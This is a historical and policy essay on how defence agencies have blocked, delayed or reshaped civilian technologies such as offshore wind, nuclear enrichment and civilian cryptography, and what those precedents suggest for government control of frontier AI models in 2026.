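# When defence establishments have blocked or slowed civilian technologies, and what that predicts for AI

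## How defence agencies can stop a civilian technology

Defence establishments, meaning armed forces, defence ministries and the intelligence agencies tied to them, sometimes object on national security grounds to technologies that civilians want to build, sell or publish, with very different results. On 4 November 2024 the Swedish government followed its armed forces' advice and refused permits for 13 offshore wind farms, according to *Havsbaserad vindkraft* (2024), the slides for the ministers' press conference. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, was much less successful. It had fought since the 1970s for authority over encryption, the scrambling of messages so that outsiders cannot read them, according to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*. In January 2000 the US government freed most exports of encryption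 products through the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000).

Why one objection prevailed and the other failed is now a pressing question, because in 2026 US agencies began to use some of the same powers on the most capable AI models. Defence agencies could slow AI considerably if the conditions that favoured the Swedish armed forces also hold for it, but they may achieve little more than a delay if AI is more like encryption.

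A *security objection* here means a claim by a defence establishment that a civilian technology would harm national security. If the objection has any effect, the authorities *block* the technology entirely, *delay* it, or *reshape* it so that it arrives in a changed form, for instance with less precision. These outcomes can overlap. A product sold in a weakened version for ten years and at full strength afterwards is both reshaped and delayed. Delay is the hardest to establish, because it requires guessing when the technology would have arrived without the objection. Whether a project is blocked or merely reshaped often depends on whether engineers can find a *mitigation*, a technical or operating change that removes the military harm while letting the project go ahead. The Swedish ministers maintained that no technical fix could make up for all the problems the wind farms would cause.

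### Six levers

A defence agency usually acts on its objection at a *decision point*, a step at which the project needs someone's permission, such as a licence, a planning consent or a grant of radio frequencies. Six levers recur, differing in who holds them and in what happens if nobody acts. Under a default of "go", the project proceeds unless an official intervenes, so the agency has to notice the technology and act in time. Under a default of "stop", the project cannot proceed until it is approved, so delay helps the objector.

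Defence agencies can stop a civilian technology by having it kept secret. Classification binds the officials and contractors who handle government information, but a *secrecy order* can also bind a private inventor who has never worked for the state, by forbidding disclosure of what is in a patent application. In the United States, the patent office screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects and shows any matches to the defence agencies. If the head of an agency concludes that publication would be detrimental to national security, the Commissioner of Patents "shall order that the invention be kept secret" under the U.S. Code's provision on *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*. The order lasts a year, and the commissioner must renew it whenever the agency certifies that the national interest still requires it. During a war or a declared national emergency,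 it continues without renewal. An inventor who discloses the invention risks a fine, prison and the loss of the patent. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, but Nestor (2026) points out in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* that the inventor may not know why the office singled out the application, which makes a successful appeal unlikely.

Secrecy orders are severe but rare. The patent office receives about 600,000 applications a year, and IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) puts the number that end under a secrecy order at about 50. The office's statistics in Steven Aftergood's *Invention Secrecy Activity* show that new orders rose from 45 in fiscal 2020 to 356 in fiscal 2024, but even 356 is only about one application in 1,700. The Navy and the Air Force sponsored 281 of the 2024 orders. The NSA sponsored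 two, its only ones in five years. Secrecy orders also affect only people who want a patent and file before they publish. Nestor argues that a 2013 reform of patent law weakened the orders further by giving inventors more room to disclose first and file afterwards.

Export controls require a government licence before goods, software or knowledge go to foreigners, but do not restrict domestic use. In the United States the Commerce Department issues the licences. The Defense Department takes part under a procedure that President Clinton set out in *Executive Order 12981* (1995), to which the U.S. Code's 2018 export control provisions still refer. Defense may review any application. It has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give reasons and a legal basis for a denial. If it sends nothing in time, Commerce treats it as having no objection. When departments disagree, the chair of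 a working committee decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to a panel of assistant secretaries, then to a cabinet-level board, and then to the President. The panel and the board both decide by majority, and the order gave Defense one vote in five on each, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Central Intelligence Agency attended without a vote. The military therefore cannot block a licence by itself, though it can appeal as far as the President. Officials have 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President, not counting time spent waiting for more information or checking the buyer.

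So an exporter cannot ship a controlled item without a licence, but if Defense does not respond during the review, the application can proceed.

Commerce can also put a product under control overnight by sending an "is informed" letter. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that this letter notifies a single company, in confidence, that a particular export now needs a licence. On 12 June 2026 Commerce sent one to the AI company Anthropic about two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that these letters need no formal sign-off from State, Defense or Energy (S&P Global, 2026). The letter is therefore not a clear example of a military veto, because a defence agency has to persuade Commerce to send one and cannot formally block one it opposes.

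A defence establishment sometimes needs nobody's permission to restrict a civilian technology, because it owns the system. The US Secretary of Defense runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) for military and civilian users. Until May 2000 the government deliberately degraded the civilian signal, according to *Selective Availability* on the official GPS website. No company had applied for anything, so there was no refusal to appeal. The default was to withhold an accurate civilian signal until a president changed the policy. The law can limit what the owner does, however. The same site's summary of the *United States Code* lists a duty to provide the civilian service continuously, worldwide and free of direct charges, which makes providing it the legal default.

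Defence agencies can stop a civilian technology through a formal say in another body's decision, as the Swedish armed forces did with offshore wind. Anyone who wants to build a wind farm in Sweden's economic zone, the belt of sea beyond its territorial waters, needs a permit from the government, so a project cannot go ahead unless the government approves it. The armed forces only advise, but the law gives their advice extra weight. When the government refused one of the 13 farms, in *Ansökan om tillstånd enligt lagen (1992:1140) om Sveriges ekonomiska zon* (2024), it relied on a rule in the environmental code that gives defence precedence where national interests in an area are incompatible and defence needs the area for an installation. Radio works in a similar way, since a network cannot operate without a licence for its frequencies. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission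 grants the licence, and the Defense Department and other federal users of the airwaves submit their objections through a branch of the Commerce Department.

Defence ministries are also customers, often large ones. A ministry can make a contract conditional on a change to the product, or pay for exclusive use. The technology goes ahead unless the supplier accepts such terms, and a supplier that sells mainly to civilians can turn the money down. Purchasing power probably matters most in a young industry whose first big buyer is the state. The ministry's influence is also hard to trace afterwards, since a company need not tell anyone why it redesigned a product.

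The last method is a request with no legal force, in which an official asks a company to wait or a researcher to show a draft before publication. The technology again goes ahead by default. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409*, signed on 2 June 2026, made this kind of request a standing arrangement for AI. It called for a voluntary framework that lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA determines which models have strong enough cyber abilities to qualify. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing of any kind.

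A request works better when the agency making it has stronger powers to fall back on. The letter to Anthropic went out ten days after the order, and Kessler told the committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't take part voluntarily. The arrangement is still formally voluntary, but a developer deciding whether to take part would be unwise to ignore those tools.

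### Slowing development and slowing release

*Frontier AI* means the most capable general AI models at a given time. Developers train these models on very large amounts of data, which sets their *weights*, the numerical parameters that determine how they behave. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own computers and answer users' requests over the internet, so users never have access to the model itself. Others publish *open-weight models*, which anyone can download and run. Publishing a model's weights is nearly irreversible, and according to the Harvard Law Review essay, US export rules exempt software already in wide circulation.

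Slowing development means making the next AI model take longer to build, for example by depriving its makers of staff, computing power or permission to train. Slowing release means making customers wait for a model that already exists and that its maker can go on using. The difference hardly arises for a wind farm, which does not exist until someone builds it, but it matters a great deal for software. A program without an export licence still runs on its author's machine, and an AI model that the public cannot reach may still help its developer write the next one. A long delay in release could still slow development indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for training.

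Nearly all the measures described above restrict the release of a technology, but the June 2026 letter shows that one can also restrict who does the research. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any foreign person could have the models, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, some of whom were presumably working on them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Commerce restored access two weeks later for those employees and a list of approved organisations. Soon afterwards, Commerce withdrew the controls altogether.

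### The choice of cases

The nine cases run from nuclear secrecy after 1945 to the US government's dealings with AI developers in 2026. Each involves a civilian technology, an objection on security grounds and enough documentation to tell who decided. In most of them a defence agency objected. The June 2026 letter came from the Commerce Department, but is included because it is the nearest thing yet to a security veto on a frontier model. The cases cover all six levers, so they are suitable for comparing mechanisms, but they cannot be used to calculate a success rate because nobody knows how many objections defence agencies have raised.

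The biggest gap in the evidence concerns cases where the agencies succeeded quietly. At the end of fiscal 2024 the United States had 6,471 secrecy orders in force on inventions, and outsiders know almost nothing about what they cover. The current criteria are unreleased, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group that tracks government secrecy. The last readable list of sensitive subjects dates from 1971 and includes inflatable boats and solar photovoltaic generators. Nestor reports that researchers who asked for newer versions received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. Few of these orders reach a court, and informal requests that recipients obey do not appear even in the statistics.

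Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has been compiling a survey of technologies that people delayed, gave up or never built. In an online comment, Maas put the total at about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need proper study. The essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on the legal site Verfassungsblog, draws on this survey. Some of its cases involve no decision at all. English inventors, for example, left mechanised sawmills alone for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Other cases were deliberate. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network, and states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes ever begun or considered. Maas argues that any such list is too short, because abandoned projects leave few records and later observers tend to assume that they would never have worked.

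Maas concludes from this that people should be slightly more optimistic about restraint in AI than they usually are. He also concedes that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier in the past, including a long delay before any profitable use and control by a single institution. In the forum version, *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, he adds that it is "not yet my view" that restraint is warranted. The survey covers the wider literature to which the nine cases belong, but its deliberate cases are mostly of a different kind, in which a state gives up a project of its own, often a weapon. A defence agency that stops a civilian technology gives up nothing itself, and others bear the loss. One would expect that to happen more readily, but the 160 cases cannot show whether it does.

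The well-known disputes are a biased sample. They became well known because someone with lawyers, customers or a university behind them fought back, and agencies probably lose a larger share of these disputes than of those that never became public. The known cases may therefore make defence establishments look weaker than they are. Objections that officials considered but dropped as hopeless also go unrecorded, which has the opposite effect.

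Most of the records are American. Sweden, which publishes its refusals with reasons, is the main exception among the nine. The United States publishes its executive orders, questions its officials in public hearings and releases some old files on request, so its disputes are unusually easy to reconstruct. In a country where a general can stop a project with a telephone call, there may be no licence, appeal or other record for historians to find.

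## Nuclear information and secret patents

The United States has kept nuclear energy under security control for longer than any other field of civilian knowledge. The army built the first atomic bombs in secret during the Second World War. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the work from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a five-member civilian body. But it kept the army's rigid controls on information, according to the history *Security Classification of Information*. The Energy Department later inherited these powers and still uses them, and it updated its procedures in *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018).

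### Secret from the moment of creation

Officials normally make information secret by reviewing it and deciding that it is sensitive. Congress instead made nuclear information secret from the moment it existed, until an official released it. It defined *restricted data* as all data about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided could safely be published. (Fissionable material here means plutonium and uranium enriched in U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction.) The definition covered new ideas even when they came from people with no connection to the government. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Anyone who passed it on with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation risked ten years in prison, and the maximum penalty was death if they intended to injure the United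 States.

Congress reinforced the secrecy by giving the Commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country. Existing owners had to give up title in return for compensation. Nobody else could own a plant for producing the material, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Inventors could not patent anything useful solely for producing the material or for weapons, and had to report such inventions to the Commission within 60 days. A company needed a licence to use atomic energy commercially. Before issuing one, the Commission had to report on that use to the President and wait 90 days while Congress considered the report.

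The armed forces had lost control of the programme but kept a strong influence over it. The Commission had to consult a Military Liaison Committee of War and Navy Department representatives on everything the Committee itself considered relevant to military applications, including the control of information about weapons. If the Committee objected to a decision, it could complain to the Secretaries of War and the Navy. Either Secretary could take the matter to the President, who made the final decision. The Defense Department has a similar role in export licensing today, with a right to be heard and to appeal but no veto.

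By 1954 a complete monopoly was harder to justify. The Soviet Union had tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, so secrecy no longer kept the weapon from the main rival. Britain was building a power reactor, American manufacturers and utilities wanted to enter the business, and President Eisenhower had proposed sharing peaceful nuclear technology with other countries. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let companies own and run reactors under licence, patent civilian nuclear inventions and see restricted data once their staff had security clearances. It also let the government share information with other countries under formal agreements. The act kept the restricted data category and the Military Liaison Committee, and the government continued to own the reactor fuel until 1964.

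The US government's monopoly barred private companies from nuclear power for eight years, but it probably did not delay the first commercial reactors by much, because nobody in 1946 had a design that could compete with coal.

### The gas centrifuge

Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent U-235, and enriching it is the hardest step towards a uranium bomb. Most reactor fuel is also made by enrichment, so the technology has both civilian and military uses. The wartime project settled on gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers in enormous plants. Its managers had dropped the gas centrifuge, which spins the gas at high speed to separate the heavier molecules from the lighter ones, partly because the trial machines kept breaking down.

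Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, used declassified files to reconstruct how the US government came to worry about gas centrifuges again. In 1954 Brazil tried to buy three small centrifuges from a West German firm. They would have needed many years to produce enough material for a bomb, but the State Department still judged the sale contrary to American interests. The Allied occupation authorities in West Germany refused permission.

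Gas centrifuges soon improved. The scientist Gernot Zippe had solved many of the technical problems while a prisoner in the Soviet Union, and he later brought the results to an unclassified project at the University of Virginia. In *Cooperation in the Field of Gas Centrifuge*, Marshall (1959), the Commission's head of classification, explained the rule in force that December. The Commission could declassify experimental design work, but had to classify it once it became apparent that the work could reasonably be used to produce large quantities of U-235.

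In February 1960, in *Control of and Cooperation in Gas Centrifuge Research and Development Technology*, the Atomic Energy Commission warned that 20 to 30 foreign countries might shortly be able to build and run a centrifuge production plant. Burr describes a report from the same month in which Union Carbide, the contractor that ran the Oak Ridge laboratory, estimated that a small centrifuge plant would need about four megawatts of power, against hundreds or even thousands for gaseous diffusion, and would not be too difficult to hide. Union Carbide estimated that a country such as Germany or Sweden might produce weapons material in about five years, and that Cuba or Egypt might do so in eight with help from an industrial country.

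The Commission could classify American work, but it believed that the most advanced programme was in West Germany, which now made its own decisions. In April 1960, according to its paper *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), it thought the West Germans and the Dutch were unwilling to classify their research, and it considered collaborating with them or even declassifying its own. American officials sounded out both governments and the British that July and found them more receptive than expected. The West Germans mainly feared that secret research would look like a weapons programme, which they had promised not to have. News of the talks leaked, but Bonn announced in October that it would classify the work, and the Dutch followed early in 1961. This informal understanding became known as the "gentlemen's agreement". Kleemans contrasts it with 1946, when the Netherlands and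 Norway had been asking the Americans for classified information.

The Commission gave very few people in the United States access to centrifuge information. A task force reported in January 1967 that only 495 Americans had ever held clearances for it, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion and more than 500,000 for nuclear weapons. Private companies could do little serious work on centrifuges because their staff could not see what the government's researchers had already learned.

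John McCone, the Commission's chairman, thought secrecy "worth trying" but doubted from the start that it would last, since an industrial country such as Switzerland could develop the centrifuge by itself. British experts also pointed out that published research was already enough to build inefficient centrifuges. The secret lasted about 15 years. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to build centrifuge plants together, and in the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had worked for a Dutch contractor on the project, took the designs home. Khan's organisation later supplied Iran and North Korea. Burr stresses that Khan's associates also had to buy specialised equipment through secret networks abroad, because the stolen designs were not enough. The secrecy agreement therefore delayed the spread of the technology without preventing it, and it did not stop the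 Europeans from using centrifuges commercially.

### Secrets that private people produced

The government tested its claim over privately produced information in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist without a security clearance, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department asked the magazine to leave out the technical details. The editors refused, the government sued, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren forbade publication of the disputed passages while the case continued.

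American courts almost never stop a publication in advance. Eight years earlier the Supreme Court had let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren said this case was different because the Papers were about past events, and because Congress had expressly allowed injunctions to protect restricted data. He accepted that readers could not build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but thought it might help a medium-sized country to build one sooner. Because that harm would be grave and irreversible, he considered wrongly allowing publication much worse than wrongly blocking it.

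The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter from an amateur researcher containing much the same information. The government then dropped the case because it had no secret left to protect, which also let it keep a favourable trial ruling that it might have lost on appeal. The article appeared in November, after the injunction had delayed it by about half a year. No appeals court has ever decided whether the government can claim as its secret an idea that a private citizen worked out from public material.

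Officials have since rarely used their power to classify privately generated nuclear information. After public interest groups criticised the idea of private restricted data, the Energy Department adopted a rule in 1998 that allows only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to classify such information, and requires them to do so in writing and announce it publicly, according to Secrecy News (2001), a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. In practice, the department therefore no longer relies on such information being secret automatically.

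The Secretary used this procedure in 2001 for SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. The Australian company Silex Systems had been developing it since 1992, and the American enrichment company USEC had bought rights to it in 1996. In June 2001 the department announced that "certain elements" of the process were classified, without identifying them. An official told the newsletter Secrecy News that the procedure had been "non-adversarial" and that the owners would not contest the decision. They may not have minded much, because secrecy also kept the details from competitors. Secrecy News later called SILEX a unique case, but corrected this after the head of the department's classification office recalled at least one other, also involving lasers.

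Classification did not block SILEX, a laser enrichment process. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process, although the Federation of American Scientists and other arms control advocates had argued that it made it easier for more countries to get nuclear weapons. Wald's *Will Laser Enrichment Be the Future of Nuclear Fuel?* still treats laser enrichment as a future technology. It is hard to blame secrecy for the wait, since the company had permission to build.

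### The Invention Secrecy Act

Restricted data covers only nuclear matters. For everything else, the government's main tool against private inventors is the secrecy order, which it first used in the First World War and revived in the Second. By 1951 many orders were about to lapse, because the coming peace treaty with Japan would legally end the war and automatically release the patents. Congress passed the Invention Secrecy Act to prevent that. Nestor quotes the reasoning that people develop inventions useful in war "during times of peace". The Act required yearly renewals in peacetime, but President Truman's 1950 emergency declaration kept the orders in force without them until 1979.

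The US patent office (USPTO) screens even provisional applications for sensitive subjects. Everyone at a defence agency who sees an application must sign and date a record of access. If the agency asks for secrecy, the Commissioner of Patents must order it. The USPTO notice *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2025) describes three types of order. The mildest prevents only disclosures that would amount to an unlawful export. Another requires the inventor to handle the application like any other classified document, and a general order covers the remaining cases. Examiners continue to assess the application, but if they find that it deserves a patent, they cannot proceed until the agency lifts the order.

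An inventor can petition the patent office to cancel or loosen the order. The office forwards the petition to the defence agency, which then judges its own decision. The office expects few petitions, about five a year for cancellation and 20 for permission to disclose or a change in the terms.

Inventors can also claim compensation. Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* explains that if the inventor and the agency cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor must sue for the rest. But it is very difficult to prove what a secret invention would have earned. In *Constant v. United States* (1980) the court accepted that lost financing and licensing deals could justify a claim, but after the trial the inventor got nothing because the evidence of damage was too speculative. A 1980 congressional report called the right to compensation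 "more illusory than real".

The patent office uses the term "John Doe" orders for those imposed on private inventors, who are neither government employees nor contractors. The latest official table, which Aftergood maintains, runs to the end of September 2024 and shows no new John Doe orders that year. There were 29 in fiscal 2021, one in 2022 and 25 in 2023, and the Federation of American Scientists counted 43 in 2018. For fiscal 2025 the patent attorney Hansen (2026), in *Your patent sucks*, gives 18 John Doe orders and a total of 6,543 orders in force, up from 6,471 a year earlier.

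The number of secrecy orders in force keeps growing because agencies rarely lift them. In the four years to September 2024, agencies had the patent office impose 629 orders and lifted 73. But most of the orders bind people whom the government already pays and who presumably knew that their work was sensitive. The Act blocks perhaps 15 unsuspecting private inventors a year on average, and in the 1970s a few of those blocked were cryptographers.

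### Why control held

Nuclear controls worked best when they applied to materials and plants. The government owned all the plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and until centrifuges improved, producing more took a plant that drew as much power as a city. A private company could not build one secretly, and few foreign governments could afford one. Information was much harder to contain. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites the philosopher Toby Ord's work on how Soviet spies undermined the wartime project's security. The *Progressive* case ended after the Madison newspaper published a letter.

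The centrifuge comes close to a test of this explanation. The same Commission applied the same secrecy to it, with help from allied governments, but centrifuge plants could be small and used little power. The designs leaked within about 15 years, though even then Pakistan also needed foreign equipment. Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, but treaties, inspections and American security guarantees also kept that number low, and it is difficult to say how much secrecy added. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining legal limits on some AI research with controls on a physical input, computer chips.

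The government's head start also mattered, because no company yet had customers, factories or investors to defend when Congress took ownership in 1946. When businesses later wanted reactors, Congress gave way within a few years on everything except the fuel and the secrets. An agency that tries to take control of a technology that already has paying users faces opponents that the Atomic Energy Commission never had.

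## Research on codes, 1975–1982

By the early 1950s the NSA had a near-monopoly on serious cryptography in the United States, but no law protected it the way the Atomic Energy Act protected nuclear secrets. Mathematicians could also work on codes without government-owned material. The monopoly lasted mainly because few outsiders needed codes. Around 1970 banks and computer companies began to want them.

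A modern encryption system has an algorithm, the fixed procedure that scrambles a message, and a key, a changeable number that determines how the procedure scrambles it. Designers assume that an enemy knows the algorithm, so security depends on the key. Computers store keys as strings of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. An eavesdropper can try them all, which cryptographers call a brute-force attack. If the key is too short, this works even when the algorithm has no flaws.

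### The Data Encryption Standard

The National Bureau of Standards, the Commerce Department agency now called NIST, wanted a single encryption method for unclassified government data. It invited companies to submit designs in 1973 and again in 1974, and published one from IBM for comment in March 1975, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*. IBM had been developing encryption for banks since Lloyd's Bank in London asked how to secure its cash machines. The bureau had little experience with codes, so it asked the NSA to judge the entries.

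The fullest account of what the NSA did next is *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), by the agency's own historian. He wrote it for readers with security clearances, and the government later released much of the text. Johnson says the agency was divided. Its eavesdroppers feared that a good commercial standard would spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists, whose messages they wanted to read. But the NSA also had to protect American communications, and it had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting government and defence industry telephone calls on a large scale. The agency decided to help with the standard.

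Officials then tried to limit the damage to their ability to eavesdrop. They hoped that one influential standard would displace its competitors and leave fewer systems to worry about. They also wanted it to resist everything except brute force, while remaining "weak enough to still permit an attack of some nature" by someone with very expensive equipment. The NSA therefore helped IBM strengthen the algorithm, including its S-boxes, the tables that replace one group of bits with another. It also tried to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

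In 1977 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford University, calculated how long it would take to try every possible 56-bit key. There are about 72 quadrillion, and a machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, could try them all in about 20 hours. Richard Clayton, a security researcher at Cambridge, summarises their paper design as a $20 million machine that would recover one key a day. By the same arithmetic, the machine would have needed about five minutes for a 48-bit key and seven months for a 64-bit one. A difference of a few bits therefore determined whether a large intelligence agency could routinely read the encrypted traffic.

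Other critics estimated that such a machine would cost about $9 million. In response to the objection, the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop in 1976 on how to design one. It kept the 56-bit key, promised to re-evaluate the algorithm every five years, and adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977. Nobody publicly demonstrated such a machine until 1998.

Some critics also suspected a trap door, a hidden flaw that would let the NSA read messages without searching for the key. The NSA had influenced the S-boxes, and nobody would explain how IBM had chosen them. The Senate Intelligence Committee investigated and cleared the agency, but this reassured few academics.

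Outside researchers eventually settled the question. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, which deduces a key by comparing the scrambled versions of many pairs of slightly different messages. It worked well against several similar systems but gave little practical help against DES. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, explained that IBM had known of the attack by 1974, had designed the S-boxes to resist it, and had kept quiet after discussions with the NSA. As late as 1981 the NSA's staff knew of no quicker attack on DES than trying every key.

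The critics were right about the key, but there was no trap door. The NSA and IBM could not have refuted the trap-door charge in 1977 without revealing the attack.

### The elliptic-curve seeds

A similar suspicion arose over ECDSA, a standard for digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. NIST adopted it in 2000 with a set of recommended elliptic curves, the mathematical objects it runs on. Each curve had a *seed*, an arbitrary-looking number from which anyone could recompute part of the curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, according to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026). An agency that secretly knew of a rare type of weak curve could have tried seeds until one produced such a curve.

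The usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had made the seeds by scrambling a joke sentence. *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Schneier, 2023) reports that Solinas later tried to reconstruct the seeds but had forgotten the sentence. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers using the company's Claude model showed that there had been no sentence and that the seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, which someone at the NSA had started with the time on the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998.

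Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, reproduced the result with his own program and calculated how many options the NSA could have had. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, so even if the agency had picked the best second and then chosen among the first 16 usable curves, it would have had only about a billion options. The method cryptographers had proposed for planting a weak curve relied on roughly a trillion times as many. Valsorda still cannot explain why about half of the valid seeds never appeared in the standard, but his calculation makes a generous allowance for that.

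The suspicion had some basis. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, points out that the NSA did put a backdoor into another standard, the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Users could not tell the agency's honest contributions from the dishonest one because it explained neither. Most specialists trusted the curves before 2026, but Valsorda believes the speculation harmed public confidence in sound systems.

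### Public-key cryptography and the Meyer letter

With DES, the sender and the recipient need the same key, so someone has to deliver it secretly beforehand. Governments had couriers for this, but two strangers who wanted to do business by computer did not. In November 1976, Diffie and Hellman's *New Directions in Cryptography* proposed giving each person two related keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key will decrypt it.

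In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) found a practical way to do this, now known as RSA after their initials. RSA works because a computer can easily multiply two very large prime numbers but cannot easily work out the primes from their product. The product can therefore be public while the primes stay private.

NSA officials regarded this as their own secret, and they first tried to control the funding. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a civilian agency that funds university research, had paid for work by both groups, and no law stopped it from paying for research on codes. It already let the NSA comment on the technical merits of some grant proposals. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited John Pasta, who ran the NSF's division for mathematics and computing, to discuss the problem. Johnson reports that Pasta thought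 academic freedom was at stake and refused to give the NSA any control over future grants.

The NSA had reviewed Rivest's grant application, but it was worded so generally that the agency's staff did not spot the threat and returned it without comment. The Office of Naval Research had also paid for part of the work. When the NSA's new director, Admiral Bobby Inman, asked that office to consult the NSA about future grants, it agreed. The NSF, a civilian funder, had already refused a similar request, and it was probably the more important of the two for mathematicians who wanted nothing to do with the armed forces.

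The International Traffic in Arms Regulations required a licence to export military goods, including cryptographic equipment, and some NSA officials also wondered whether publishing a paper that foreigners could read might count as an export. In July 1977, while the agency was still considering the idea, an employee named Joseph Meyer acted on it alone. He wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a symposium in Ithaca, New York, and argued that many of the papers would need government approval.

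Meyer wrote his letter on plain paper and did not mention his employer. The journalist Deborah Shapley identified him and reported in *Science* that the NSA was harassing researchers. Johnson, who is otherwise frank about what the NSA wanted, treats the letter as Meyer's own initiative, though it was natural to suspect that the agency had arranged an unofficial threat. The letter reached the IEEE within days of Inman's appointment and caused his first public controversy.

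The letter frightened scholars, who asked lawyers whether the government might arrest them. At MIT, Rivest and his colleagues held back copies of their paper for some months while the university looked into the law. Stanford's general counsel advised Hellman to present his students' work himself. According to SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA*, the students stood silently beside him, and Hellman asked the audience to consider his words theirs in every respect except the legal one.

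The government took no action against any of the speakers. In May 1978, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel advised the White House that the government could not constitutionally use the export rules to make private scientists seek approval before disclosing their ideas about codes.

### Two secrecy orders

The Invention Secrecy Act was a stronger legal tool, since it clearly covered private inventors. In April 1978, at the NSA's request, the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two applications from inventors who did not work for the government. One came from George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had designed an encryption device with a student. The other came from Carl Nicolai and three partners in Seattle, who had invented a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and citizens' band radio.

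Davida's university protested, and the government lifted his order in June. A few days later Frank Cassell, an assistant chancellor, told a Senate subcommittee that the case left many questions about the government's authority to impose such orders on university researchers, according to Higher Education Daily's *Universities, Researches Make Little from Patented Inventions* (1978). The formal appeal had played no part in the reversal. Howard Bremer, a patent lawyer involved in the case, explained in *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (1978) that the usual argument would have been that too much of the material was already public. Instead, the government apparently lifted the order after university administrators approached it directly.

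Nicolai and his partners, who had no university to support them, went to the press and their senator, and waited until October for their order to be lifted. Six months is a short delay compared with other secrecy orders, some of which have lasted decades, and the merits of the inventions don't easily explain the difference. Davida and Nicolai made the orders a public embarrassment, which gave the NSA a reason to reconsider that it would not have had if they had obeyed quietly.

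### Inman's case for restraint

By then Inman had asked two groups of advisers what to do about public cryptography. The senior officials among them offered him three choices. He could do nothing, which one of the agency's codebreaking groups wanted because it thought any public argument would remind foreign governments to buy better codes. He could ask Congress for new powers, or he could seek voluntary cooperation.

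Inman first tried legislation. The NSA's chief lawyer drafted a bill to create a US Cryptologic Board, which could have restricted the spread of sensitive material for up to five years. Offenders would have faced five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The bill never became law. Congress and the White House both wanted to free American business from Pentagon restrictions, and in November 1977 President Carter gave the Commerce Department responsibility for protecting information that was sensitive for reasons other than national security. The NSA and Commerce fought over the boundary between their responsibilities for the rest of Carter's term.

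NSA officials also compared codes with nuclear weapons, but the public saw nothing like the same danger in them.

That left persuasion, so Inman visited the University of California at Berkeley, where he and a hostile group of professors talked past each other for an hour. Then Michael Heyman, the vice chancellor, asked the professors what they would do if the admiral was telling the truth and national security really was in danger. According to Johnson, the mood changed at once, and the professors began to discuss compromises. They wanted an intermediary that both sides trusted, and the American Council on Education, a universities' association, agreed to be one, with funding from the NSF.

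In January 1979 Inman made his argument in the first public speech by an NSA director. He said there were "serious dangers to our broad national interests" if information about codes spread without control inside the United States. He pointed out that the NSA would not still be intercepting foreign messages if it did not sometimes break them, and that foreign governments might therefore learn from American research how to protect their own. He accepted that the government should interfere only in the most difficult cases.

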